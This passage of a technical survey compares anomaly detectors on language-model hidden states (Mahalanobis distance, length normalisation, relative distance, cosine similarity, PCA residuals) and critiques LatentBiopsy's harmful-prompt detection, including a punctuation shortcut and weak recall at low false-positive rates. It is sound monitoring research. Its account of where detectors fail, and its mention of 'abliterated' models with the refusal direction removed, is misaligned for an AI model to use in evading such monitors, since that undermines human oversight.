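Dividing by length can restore a lost signal, such as the shift of 20 standard deviations that was undetectable under a multivariate t distribution with five degrees of freedom and 4,096 coordinates. It raises recall at a 1% false positive rate from 1% to about 89% if the mean is zero, half of the coordinates have a variance of 1 and the other half 0.01, and the shift is along one of the low-variance coordinates.

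The result depends heavily on the variances, however. If all 4,096 variances were equal, D² around a zero mean would depend only on a vector's length. Since normalised vectors all have the same length, every one, normal or anomalous, would have a D² of exactly 4,096, and the detector would be useless.

Dividing by length can also introduce a random scale where there was none. Suppose the vectors are Gaussian with mean zero, and 100 of the 4,096 directions hold nearly all the variance. The squared length then varies by about 14% from one input to the next. Dividing by length passes this variation on to the other 3,996 directions and raises the standard deviation of D² from 91 to about 580. This may be why division made the detector slightly worse on the two ViTs whose lengths were already well behaved.

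With a non-zero mean, dividing by the length removes only part of the scale, because the squared length is roughly ‖μ‖² + W · tr Σ and the first term doesn't change with W. Doubling W from 1 to 2 doubles D² without normalisation. After normalisation, D² still rises by about 33% if the mean is as long as a typical deviation from it, and by about 82% if the mean is three times as long. (These figures leave out the single direction of the mean.) In the RoBERTa classifier of Podolskiy and colleagues, requests had an average cosine of 0.96 with the mean of their intent, which corresponds to a mean about 3.4 times as long as a typical deviation. Division would therefore remove little of the variation in W for that classifier.

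Dividing by length works much better if the scale applies to the whole vector, mean included. If x = s(μ + g), the division removes s exactly, however long the mean is. Kamoi and Kobayashi saw each class of images spread out along a ray, which fits this version of the model. A shared covariance can handle such rays badly. Suppose there are 100 equally common classes with perpendicular means, and each class varies in length along its own ray. Only one class in 100 contributes variance along any given ray, so the shared variance there is a hundredth of that class's own. A normal vector one standard deviation longer than average for its class then counts as ten standard deviations away, which adds 100 to its D².

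### When length carries information

Once each vector has been divided by its length, a detector can't use length. With normalised vectors, Mahalanobis distance would fail to flag the point (18, 0) in the two-dimensional example at the start, just as cosine similarity does.

Müller and Hein's results for ResNet50, an older image network and the third exception, suggest that dividing by length can remove a useful signal from real anomalies too. It reduced the share of anomalies missed from 75.5% to 65.4% for those that resemble the normal photographs, but raised it from 32.2% to 43.0% for more obvious ones.

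In other models, the plain distance can rate even images of pure noise or a single colour as normal, because their vectors are often short. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests with artificial images of this kind and counted a test as failed if the detector missed at least 10% of the images. The plain distance failed 10 tests on SwinV2 and 14 on a ViT trained with captions, while the normalised distance failed none on either model.

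Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *Dissecting Mahalanobis*, also studied images and found more cases where normalising makes detection worse. In their main comparison of 15 models, normalising reduced the average share of anomalies missed from 41.5% to 39.2%, but four models got worse. The largest improvement was on a BEiTv2 model, from 43.6% to 29.8%. On a ViT with broad pre-training and no fine-tuning on ImageNet, the share rose from 53.2% to 57.7%.

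They generalised the division by choosing how much of the length to remove:

φ_β(x) = x / ‖x‖^β.

With β = 0 the vector is unchanged, and with β = 1 its length becomes 1. Values between 0 and 1 compress differences in length, and negative values exaggerate them. Janiak and colleagues tried values from −2 to 3 and found that the best one varied widely between models and between sets of anomalies. Using the anomalies themselves to choose the best β for each model and anomaly set reduced the average share of anomalies missed to 35.8%.

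A developer looking for unknown anomalies can't choose β that way. Janiak and colleagues therefore trained a regression on other sets of anomalies to predict β from the shape of the normal vectors, which gave an average of 37.5%. This method still needs some example anomalies, and its predictions explained only a quarter of the variation in the best β.

Dividing a hidden-state vector by its length will change little if the model has already normalised it. In a token with a massive activation, one or two coordinates account for almost all of the length, so dividing by it shrinks thousands of ordinary coordinates by a factor that has little to do with them. Plotting D² against length for held-out normal inputs would show whether length is affecting the score, and this requires no anomalies.

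### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed the second repair. They were interested in anomalies that closely resemble normal inputs, which the plain distance often misses. Their relative Mahalanobis distance for class c is

R_c(x) = D_c(x)² − D_0(x)²,

where D_0 is the distance to a single background Gaussian, fitted to all the training data without regard to class. The anomaly score is the smallest R_c over the classes. In terms of likelihood, the score compares how well the nearest class explains the input with how well the background does.

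Subtraction matters most in directions where all the class means are the same. The class and background Gaussians have the same mean and variance there, so their terms cancel, leaving only the directions that separate the classes. In the earlier example, the detector missed a shift of ten standard deviations in one of 4,096 directions 89% of the time because the other directions diluted it. If that direction alone separates the classes, and does so widely, the other 4,095 terms cancel and the detector catches almost every such shift. Subtraction also reduces the effect of a random scale W, because W multiplies both distances and so terms that are equal without it still cancel.

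But the relative distance can't detect an anomaly that shifts the vector only in a direction where the class means agree. A shift of ten standard deviations in that direction adds 100 to both D_c² and D_0², so the score doesn't change. A softmax also misses these anomalies, and much of the original appeal of Mahalanobis distance was that it could detect them.

Whether subtracting a background distance helps should therefore depend on the directions in which the anomalies stand out. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that photographs of house numbers stood out from CIFAR-10 mainly in directions that barely help classification. Ren and colleagues studied a harder case, with CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10, a similar set of photographs, as the anomalies. The anomalies stood out in the 120 directions of greatest variance and looked normal in the rest. Using the relative distance raised AUROC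 from 0.750 to 0.811.

Müller and Hein's larger comparison shows the same pattern. Averaged over their 44 models, the relative distance missed 58.8% of the anomalies that resemble normal photographs, compared with 62.5% for the plain distance. On the more obvious anomalies, their averages imply that the relative distance missed slightly more, about 30.5% compared with 29.2%. On ResNet50, it missed 61.2% of the obvious anomalies, nearly double the plain distance's 32.2%.

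Ren and colleagues also tested the relative distance on the intents of CLINC150, using BERT. Without fine-tuning, the plain distance had an AUROC of 0.755 and the relative distance 0.920. BERT's vectors therefore contained much of the information needed to recognise an unfamiliar request, but variation unrelated to the intents obscured it in the plain distance. The relative distance still needed labelled requests to compute the class means. After fine-tuning, it had no advantage, scoring 0.976 against the plain distance's 0.979. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes most directions useful for telling the classes apart, which leaves little for the subtraction to remove.

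The plain distance can also get worse as a classifier improves. Ren and colleagues trained a convolutional network and tested how well the distances recognised DNA from unfamiliar bacteria. Between 50,000 and 500,000 training steps, the network's classification accuracy on test data rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, but the plain distance's AUROC fell from 0.662 to 0.531. The relative distance's AUROC rose over the same period, to 0.690.

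Normalising length and subtracting a background distance both reduce the effect of a random scale, so their benefits overlap. In Müller and Hein's tests, normalising reduced the share of anomalies missed by 7.6 points for the plain distance but only 2.9 points for the relative distance. Using both methods missed 38.9% of anomalies on average, compared with 34.9% for normalising alone.

Janiak and colleagues found the opposite order, with an average of 37.5% missed for the relative distance and 39.2% for the normalised one. The order reverses without the two models that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet, to 37.4% for the relative distance and 36.9% for the normalised one. Like the BERT results, this suggests that subtracting a background distance is most useful before fine-tuning.

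### Summarisation and translation models

A model that generates text has no classes, so with a single fitting set, the class and the background would be the same Gaussian and the relative distance would always be zero. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, avoided this by fitting the background to a broad collection of other text. Their score is the squared distance to the fitting set minus the squared distance to this background, so a negative value means the input is closer to the fitting set than to the background.

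They tested it on a summarisation model fine-tuned on BBC news and on an English–French translation model. Both have an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. The detector averaged the encoder's final-layer hidden states over all input tokens. The background was a large sample of web pages for the summarisation model and of translated web text for the translation model. The table gives the AUROC for several kinds of anomaly, and its last column gives the results for a logistic regression trained to tell the fitting set from the background.

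| Model | Anomalies | Plain distance | Relative distance | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | CNN and Daily Mail news | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.997 |
| Summarisation | Casual dialogues | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Translation | Reddit comments | 0.668 | 0.943 | 0.963 |
| Translation | Koran | 0.737 | 0.957 | 0.963 |
| Translation | Medical text | 0.704 | 0.840 | 0.813 |
| Translation | Legal text | 0.511 | 0.389 | 0.485 |

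The relative distance beat the plain one on all five sets of anomalies for summarisation and on eight of nine for translation. Ren and colleagues also computed both scores on the decoder's hidden states. There the plain distance was already much better at detecting CNN and Daily Mail articles, with an AUROC of 0.944, and subtracting a background distance raised this to 0.958. Perplexity, which measures how little probability the model assigned to its own output, scored 0.424 on these articles, worse than chance.

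Legal text was the exception. Its AUROC of 0.389 means that the relative distance usually rated it as more normal than new sentences of the kind the model was trained on. Ren and colleagues found that legal text shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set, which might explain why every method did badly on it. Subtracting the background distance may have made the relative distance do worse, because the result only measures how much closer an input is to the fitting set than to the background. An input with a squared distance of 10,000 to the fitting set and 12,000 to the background scores −2,000, so it looks very normal despite being far from both.

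The logistic regression did better than the relative distance on most of these anomalies, which is not very surprising. If the two Gaussians had the same covariance, their quadratic terms would cancel, and the relative distance would itself be a linear classifier separating normal text from background text. Using background text this way adds the assumption that anomalies resemble it more than normal inputs do. That is reasonable for unfamiliar topics, but harder to justify for misconduct, which can occur in conversations on any topic.

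Neither repair helps when the fitting set forms several clusters, which a single mean describes badly. Dividing by length does not merge clusters that point in different directions, and subtracting a background distance still leaves the fitting set with one mean. *Rainproof* (2022), a study of anomaly detection for text generators, plotted the encoder states of translation models and found several clusters. Text classifiers can avoid this problem by using one mean per class.

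Johnston and colleagues found that a simplified relative distance did worse than the plain one in preliminary tests on their newer language models with a faulty rule. Such tests are weak evidence against the method in general, but they show that its gains on BERT and translation models do not automatically carry over to detecting a change in how a model answers familiar questions.

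## Cosine similarity when a few coordinates dominate

Cosine similarity ignores length, so rescaling a whole hidden state doesn't change it. It also needs no covariance matrix, so it can be used with very few normal examples. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA to classify sentences as positive or negative, then tested whether detectors could recognise text from unrelated datasets. With one training example per class, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance, while a cosine score reached 0.954.

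Unlike Mahalanobis distance, cosine similarity uses the raw size of every coordinate, so a few large coordinates can largely decide the result. In a vector with 4,096 coordinates, one that is a hundred times larger than each of the others accounts for about 71% of the squared length. Many language models have a few such dominant coordinates, which some papers call rogue or outlier dimensions.

### Choosing a reference direction

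A detector can compare a hidden state x with the mean of the fitting set, with the nearest fitting example, or with a principal component. The formulas are

1 − cos(x, μ),

1 − max_i cos(x, x_i),

θ(x) = arccos( x · c / ‖x‖ ),

where the x_i are the fitting examples and c is a principal component of length 1. The angle θ is not yet an anomaly score, because normal inputs need not lie close to c. The detector has to compare θ with the angles of normal inputs.

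The mean takes little memory to store but describes clustered data badly. Comparing x with its nearest example handles clusters, but this requires storing every example.

All three formulas measure angles at the origin. A developer can centre the data by subtracting μ from every vector, so that the formulas measure angles at the mean instead. This works for comparisons with the nearest example or with class means, but not with the overall mean, because centring turns μ into a vector of zeros, which has no direction.

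When c is a principal component, PCA centres the fitting set to find it, but a detector can still compare c with an uncentred x. The angle between them then depends on where the whole cloud of hidden states lies relative to the origin. If the detector also centres x, the sine of the angle is r(x)/‖x − μ‖, the PCA residual for k = 1 divided by the distance from the mean.

### Splitting the cosine by coordinate

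If all directions were equally likely, the cosine between two unrelated 768-dimensional vectors would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.036, so most pairs would be nearly perpendicular. But Ethayarajh reported in 2019 that almost any two words in the final layer of GPT-2 had a cosine close to 1. Researchers call this anisotropy and usually measure it by the average cosine between randomly chosen tokens. A high average suggests that hidden states occupy a narrow cone.

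Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that the cone lies along just a few coordinate axes. A cosine is a sum with one term for each coordinate,

cos(u, v) = Σ_i u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

so they could average each term separately over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They did this for every layer of four models with 768 coordinates. They then deleted the coordinates with the largest terms, recomputed the cosines, and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained. The table shows the layer of each model with the highest average cosine.

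| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | Share from the top three | Variation explained without the top coordinate | Variation explained without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 0.763 | 0.972 | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 0.884 | 0.889 | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 0.663 | 0.945 | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.124 | 0.150 |

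In XLNet, one coordinate supplied 99.6% of the average cosine. In the next layer, the top coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others had a mean of −0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.77. After Timkey and van Schijndel deleted five coordinates, the average cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model they tested. Two older methods that give each word a single fixed vector had average cosines of 0.10 and 0.13, and no coordinate contributed more than 11% of either.

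The last two columns matter most for anomaly detection. A coordinate that is large but constant raises every cosine without necessarily changing which pairs are most similar. In BERT's layer 11, however, cosines computed without the top coordinate explained under 5% of the variation in the original cosines, so the measured similarity of two tokens depended almost entirely on one of the 768 coordinates.

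That number carries little information about meaning. The dominant coordinates responded strongly to full stops and the first position in the text. Setting them to zero in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet hardly changed the words the models predicted.

### A constant coordinate and a variable one

Suppose hidden states have 768 coordinates. One of them is always 60, and the other 767 are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. For two unrelated vectors u and v, the products of the 767 ordinary coordinates roughly cancel, so the inner product is about 60² = 3,600. The squared length of each vector is about 3,600 + 767 = 4,367. The cosine is therefore

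cos(u, v) ≈ 3,600 / 4,367 ≈ 0.82,

although the vectors have nothing in common except the constant. Subtracting the mean sets that coordinate to zero, and the average cosine falls to about 0.

This example also shows why average cosine is a disputed measure of isotropy. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) reports it alongside IsoScore, which measures how evenly variance is spread across dimensions. Here, 767 of the 768 coordinates have equal variance, so the vectors are almost perfectly isotropic by that measure despite an average cosine of 0.82.

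The effect of a constant coordinate depends on which reference vector the detector compares inputs with. If two vectors of typical length have a cosine of c in the 767 ordinary coordinates, their full cosine is about 0.82 + 0.18c. A detector that compares each input with its nearest example therefore ranks inputs almost as it would without the constant coordinate, but its scores fall in a narrower range. A fixed threshold such as 0.8 would be useless, but a threshold set on normal inputs would still work.

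The cosine to the mean changes more. If d is the straight-line distance of x from the mean, and x also has the value 60 in the constant coordinate, then

cos(x, μ) = 60 / √(3,600 + d²).

This depends only on d, so it ranks inputs exactly as straight-line distance does. The detector no longer distinguishes between directions within the other 767 coordinates, so it gives no extra weight to directions in which normal inputs hardly vary.

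A large coordinate distorts cosine similarity more when it varies between tokens, because centring does not remove the variation. Suppose the coordinate is 90 if the scored token is a full stop and 30 otherwise, and that both cases are equally common. The mean is still 60, so centring turns the two values into 30 and −30. Two otherwise unrelated vectors then have a cosine of about 900/1,667 = 0.54 if both tokens are full stops or neither is, and −0.54 if only one is. The cosine therefore depends mostly on whether just one of the tokens is a full stop.

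Standardising each coordinate with its own mean and standard deviation, as Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting does, stops the large coordinate from dominating the cosine. It becomes 1 or −1, like the others, and contributes only about 0.001.

Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising. They tested it by measuring how well cosines between words matched human similarity ratings from four datasets. Standardising improved the match in all layers except the early ones of BERT. Centring alone helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates have exceptionally high variance. Centring and then removing the seven largest principal components worked badly in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

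They also tried replacing each value with its rank within its own vector, so that a value of 180 counts only as the largest of 768 values. Ranking needs no fitting set and helped in every layer, though often less than standardising did. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) links the choice between cosines and ranks to how anisotropic the vectors are.

These tests measured word similarity, not anomaly detection. Cosine similarity between standardised vectors ignores their length, which is the diagonal Mahalanobis distance, and compares only the pattern of deviations across coordinates. A detector that uses the standardised cosine to the nearest example therefore misses an anomaly that deviates in the same pattern as a normal input but ten times as far. A developer who standardises could compute both the length and the cosine with almost no extra work.

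### Dominant coordinates in newer models

Language models newer than BERT also have dominant coordinates. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) looked for them in the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They ran 50,000 passages of Wikipedia through each model and counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median value was among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers among its 3,584 to 5,120 coordinates.

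Unlike massive activations, these coordinates are large for most inputs. Most of the outliers in the last layer were not outliers in earlier layers, and six of the eight models had many more outliers in the last layer than in any other. Middle layers often give better results anyway, and these outliers are another reason to avoid computing cosine similarity on the last layer.

In five of the models, the dominant coordinates help to predict frequent words. When Macocco and colleagues set the 38 dominant coordinates in Qwen2.5-14B to zero, the model's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 49.9% to 32.2%. Setting 38 random coordinates to zero changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. When they kept only the dominant coordinates in OLMo 2 13B, the model predicted "the" for 21,532 of the 50,000 passages.

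The dominant coordinates push predictions towards frequent words even where a rarer word is correct, and the remaining coordinates must outweigh them for the model to predict the rarer word. Gemma and OPT were exceptions, and lost less than half a point of accuracy without their dominant coordinates. StableLM lost a lot of accuracy without its dominant coordinates, but they did not push predictions towards frequent words.

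If a dominant coordinate has nearly the same value in every context, centring removes most of its effect on the cosine. But in several models, the dominant coordinates' values rise or fall with the frequency of the word the model is about to predict. A cosine computed on the last layer could therefore partly measure whether the next word is common, which is irrelevant to most anomalies. The study is about prediction and does not show how large this effect is.

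### Does attention cause high cosines?

Rare words can't be the whole explanation for anisotropy. Some researchers argue that training repeatedly pushes the vectors of rare words in the same direction, and that the hidden states drift along with them. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested this on models that read characters or bytes and so should be much less affected by rare words. All of these models had high average cosines in at least one layer. So did transformers for speech, in which every layer had an average cosine of at least 0.2.

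Godey and colleagues suggest that attention is responsible. An attention block computes how much one token draws on another from the inner product of two vectors, a query for the first token and a key for the second. Large differences between these products make attention sharp, or concentrated on a few tokens. If queries and keys each have a large common component, and the two components point in the same or opposite directions, the products become large in magnitude and sharp attention is easier to produce.

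They tested this by adding the same vector to all the inputs of an untrained transformer block. Attention became sharper as the added vector got longer. In copies of BERT saved during training, the average query and the average key gradually came to point in the same or opposite directions, while attention became sharper.

These results show that anisotropy and sharp attention occur together, but Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown whether one causes the other. The word "inherent" in their title also seems inconsistent with the low average cosines in two image transformers, ViT and MiT. For a detector, the form of the anisotropy matters more than its cause, because centring removes a constant component that all vectors share, whether it lies along one coordinate or is spread over thousands.

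In the LLaMA study, Liu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about large models. They infer from the success of cosine similarity that LLaMA's hidden states are isotropic. Without fine-tuning, cosine similarity and Mahalanobis distance both had AUROCs of at least 0.990 on text from unrelated datasets. On a harder test, with unfamiliar intents from the banking and travel requests in CLINC150, cosine similarity did slightly better than Mahalanobis distance on the models with 30 and 65 billion parameters and slightly worse on those with 7 and 13 billion. On travel requests, the largest model's AUROC was 0.976 with cosine similarity and 0.959 with Mahalanobis distance.

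However, good detection is weak evidence of isotropy. In the example with a constant coordinate of 60, the average cosine was 0.82, yet the cosine to the nearest example ranked inputs almost as well as it would without that coordinate. LLaMA's hidden states could have a large constant component and still give these results.

### LatentBiopsy

*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) uses angles to detect harmful prompts without any harmful examples in the fitting set. Its method, LatentBiopsy, takes the last token's hidden state from each of 200 harmless instructions. It finds the first principal component c of these vectors and computes the uncentred angle θ between each vector and c. It then fits a Gaussian with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ to the 200 angles. The score of a new prompt is the negative log-likelihood of its angle, which gives the same ranking as |θ −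 μ₀|/σ₀. An angle can therefore be anomalous if it is too large or too small.

The argument for using an angle is that direction represents what a text is about, while length also reflects how strongly a concept is present and how deep the layer is. The cosine to the first principal component differs from the cosine to the mean, because the first component is the direction in which normal prompts vary most, which may not be close to the direction of their average.

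Llorente-Saguer tested two small Alibaba models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Each came in a base version, a version trained to follow instructions, and an "abliterated" version, with the hidden-state direction that leads to refusals removed. The test set had 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a standard collection, and 520 new harmless prompts from the same source as the fitting set. The table gives average angles and AUROCs. The AUROCs for the cosine to the mean were calculated from the reported differences.

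| Model | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts | AUROC, angle to first component | AUROC, cosine to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, base | 67° | 104° | 0.964 | 0.914 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, instruction-tuned | 67° | 103° | 0.950 | 0.919 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, abliterated | 67° | 103° | 0.952 | 0.917 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, base | 104° | 78° | 0.959 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, instruction-tuned | 101° | 75° | 0.942 | 0.951 |
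| Qwen2.5-0.5B, abliterated | 109° | 75° | 0.937 | 0.941 |

The angle to the first component was clearly better than the cosine to the mean on Qwen3.5, but the two were about equally good on Qwen2.5. The comparison slightly favours the angle, because Llorente-Saguer scored both methods at the layer where the angle did best. That choice can't explain the gap on Qwen3.5, where the angle did better at every layer.

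Harmful prompts lay at larger angles than harmless ones in Qwen3.5 and at smaller angles in Qwen2.5. A detector that flagged only large angles would work on Qwen3.5, but on Qwen2.5 it would score harmful prompts as more normal than harmless ones. Llorente-Saguer concludes that a detector has to flag unusually small angles as well as unusually large ones.

However, the reversal may only be due to the sign of the principal component, which is arbitrary because c and −c describe the same line. Replacing c with −c changes an angle θ to 180° − θ. For the base version of Qwen3.5, this turns 67° and 104° into 113° and 76°, close to the 104° and 78° of Qwen2.5. A developer could choose the sign that puts the average harmless prompt below 90°, which requires no harmful examples. Harmful prompts would then lie at larger angles in all six models. The AUROCs would not change, because the two-sided score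 is the same for either sign.

### How far the LatentBiopsy result can be trusted

Both models come from the same developer and have fewer than a billion parameters. Llorente-Saguer says the most important next step is to test other model families.

Llorente-Saguer also used the test prompts, including the harmful ones, to choose which layer to report for each model, picking the one with the highest AUROC. The method therefore needed harmful examples, though not for fitting. The resulting bias is limited, because AUROC was above 0.88 at all 24 layers of every model and varied by less than 0.08.

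A more serious problem for deployment is recall at a low false positive rate. The paper reports precision at 90% recall, which implies that a threshold catching 90% of the harmful prompts also flags 7% to 13% of the harmless ones. It doesn't report recall at a 1% false positive rate, but the angles allow a rough estimate. Harmful prompts lay on average 2.3 to 2.5 standard deviations from the harmless mean. If the angles of harmless prompts are Gaussian, a two-sided threshold that flags 1% of them is at 2.58 standard deviations, so the average harmful prompt would fall just short of it.

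The angles of harmful prompts had a standard deviation of only 2° to 3°, so most would fall just short of the threshold, and recall would be about 2% to 25%, depending on the model. True recall is probably lower. For the base version of Qwen3.5, Gaussian angles would give an AUROC of 0.983 instead of the reported 0.964, which suggests that more harmless prompts have extreme angles than they would under a Gaussian distribution.

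The tight cluster of harmful angles is suspicious, since harmful requests cover many subjects. Llorente-Saguer suggests that AdvBench prompts may share a narrow style. Llorente-Saguer's follow-up, *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), reports that every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop, compared with 0.1% of the harmless instructions. A classifier that used only final punctuation separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99.

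LatentBiopsy reads the last token, and the first paper describes no step that removes punctuation, so its detector may have compared full stops with ordinary words. That would explain why the harmful angles were so similar and why the detector separated harmful prompts from 250 harmless but aggressive-sounding ones with an AUROC of 1.000. According to the follow-up, none of those 250 prompts ended in punctuation. In the older models that Timkey and van Schijndel studied, full stops strongly affected the dominant coordinates. A coordinate with very high variance pulls the first principal component towards itself, though nobody has shown that this happened in the Qwen models.

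In the follow-up, Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation and tested 12 models from four families, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The angle to the mean of the harmless prompts and the projection onto their first principal component could be fitted without harmful examples. Both scores had AUROCs below 0.78 on every model and caught less than 5% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate.

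Neither score exactly matches LatentBiopsy's. The follow-up also took each coordinate's largest value over all tokens instead of using the last token's values, and it added harmful prompts from other collections. The weaker results are therefore not due to punctuation alone, but they make it doubtful that the original AUROCs measured harmfulness.

These vectors still contained the information needed to detect harmful prompts. A direction trained on 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples had an average AUROC of 0.982 and caught 79.7% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate. Abliterated models gave almost the same AUROC as instruction-tuned ones, which supports the first paper's claim that a model can represent harmfulness even when it cannot refuse.

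The difference between the average harmful and harmless vectors, a simpler version of the trained direction, lay at about 82° to the first principal component of the harmless prompts. The direction in which harmless prompts vary most is therefore nearly perpendicular to the one that separates them from harmful prompts, so there is little reason to expect a detector that uses only the first component to succeed.

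A chat format that ends every prompt with the same marker would avoid much of the punctuation problem. In the follow-up, Llorente-Saguer read the last token of four instruction-tuned models, and using the model's chat format raised the trained direction's recall from 69.3% to 90.8%. The marker can still carry information about a full stop earlier in the prompt, so a fair test of LatentBiopsy would also need to remove final punctuation.

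## PCA residuals and the number of components kept

The PCA residual measures the part of a hidden state that lies outside the leading principal components. It therefore suits anomalies like Llorente-Saguer's harmful prompts, which differed from the harmless ones mostly in directions other than the first component. It is hard to decide how many components to keep, and so exclude from the residual. A common rule is to keep enough to cover 90% of the variance, which takes only one component in some language models.

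### Computing the residual

The developer chooses the number of components, k, and the method then has five steps.

1. Subtract the mean μ of the fitting set from every fitting vector.
2. Find the principal components of the centred vectors and keep the first k, u_1 to u_k.
3. For a new hidden state x, compute its displacement along each kept component, z_i = u_i · (x − μ).
4. Reconstruct the hidden state from these k numbers as x̂ = μ + z_1u_1 + … + z_ku_k.
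5. Use the length of the difference, r = ‖x − x̂‖, as the anomaly score.

Because the components are perpendicular,

r² = ‖x − μ‖² − (z_1² + … + z_k²),

so the detector doesn't need the other p − k components.

The residual gives the kept directions no weight and the others equal weight. It therefore ranks inputs as Mahalanobis distance would if the kept directions had infinite variance and all the others had the same variance. This is a crude model of the data, but it avoids dividing by small, badly estimated variances, so 200 fitting prompts are enough to compute r even with 4,096 coordinates.

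The threshold still has to be set using held-out normal inputs. With k = 199, for example, the components would reproduce all 200 fitting prompts exactly, so each would have a residual of zero, but almost any new prompt would have a positive residual.

### Feature reconstruction error in image classifiers

Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, applied this score to image classifiers and called it feature reconstruction error. They had first reduced the vectors with PCA and fitted Gaussians to the result. An anomaly that differs only in the directions PCA removed can look normal after this reduction, and the reconstruction error measures that difference.

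They fitted a separate set of components for each class, because one subspace describes several clusters badly. The table gives AUROCs for a network trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the anomalies. The third column gives the results for Gaussians fitted within the kept components.

| Layer | Mahalanobis distance | Gaussians in kept components | PCA residual | Kernel PCA residual |
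|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest the output | 0.952 | 0.950 | 0.967 | 0.939 |
| Middle | 0.864 | 0.888 | 0.485 | 0.924 |
| Furthest from the output | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.772 | 0.985 |

The residual was the best score near the output and slightly worse than chance in the middle layer. Ndiour and colleagues note that PCA removes only correlations, so it describes Gaussian data better than other data. They expect activations to be less Gaussian further from the output, and kernel PCA, which can follow curved data, did much better there. However, Gaussians fitted to the kept components had an AUROC of 0.888 in the middle layer, so many of the anomalies must also have differed in directions that the residual ignores.

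Another possible reason is that few directions were left for the residual to measure. Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2022), in *Subspace Modeling for Fast Out-of-Distribution and Anomaly Detection*, report that 29 of 512 components held 99.5% of the variance in the layer nearest the output. The middle layer needed 239 of 256 components, which left only 17 directions for the residual. The counts behind the table may differ, because in the 2020 study they used Tiny ImageNet, a separate collection of photographs that served as example anomalies, to choose how much variance to keep.

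The 2022 paper also used the residual to detect defects in manufactured objects and materials. The network had been trained to classify ordinary photographs, and the components were computed from images without defects. AUROC averaged 0.984 over 15 types of objects and textures, close to the 0.991 of a more complex method. In most of the paper's tests on image classifiers, using only 20% of the fitting data lowered AUROC by less than one percentage point.

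Later comparisons were less favourable to the plain residual. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports average AUROCs of 0.748 on CIFAR-10 and 0.574 on ImageNet for the plain residual, compared with 0.959 and 0.881 for Mahalanobis distance on length-normalised vectors.

### How many components hidden states need

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, recorded language models' residual streams at nouns, verbs and adjectives in English sentences. For 16 models, they counted the principal components needed to explain 50%, 70% and 90% of the variance. They call this number the linear effective dimension. The table gives the three counts for two layers of six models.

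| Model | Coordinates | Middle layer (50% / 70% / 90%) | Final layer (50% / 70% / 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 118 / 356 / 914 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 96 / 517 / 1,925 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 9 / 50 / 452 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 8 / 130 / 794 | 11 / 70 / 611 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 310 / 896 / 2,279 | 41 / 299 / 1,550 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 240 / 727 / 2,051 | 35 / 187 / 1,119 |

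In the middle layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5-1.5B, one component accounted for at least 90% of the variance. This happens only at certain depths. Qwen2.5-1.5B needed 835 components to reach 90% in its first layer and 452 at the end.

Li and Subramani found that the collapse coincides with coordinates of unusually large size. The largest values in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B were around 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. A rough calculation shows how a few such values can take over the variance. Suppose 3% of the vectors have a value of 8,000 in one coordinate, which is close to zero in the others. The variance of that coordinate is about

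0.03 × 0.97 × 8,000² ≈ 1.86 million.

It exceeds 90% of the total as long as the other 1,535 coordinates have standard deviations below about 11.6.

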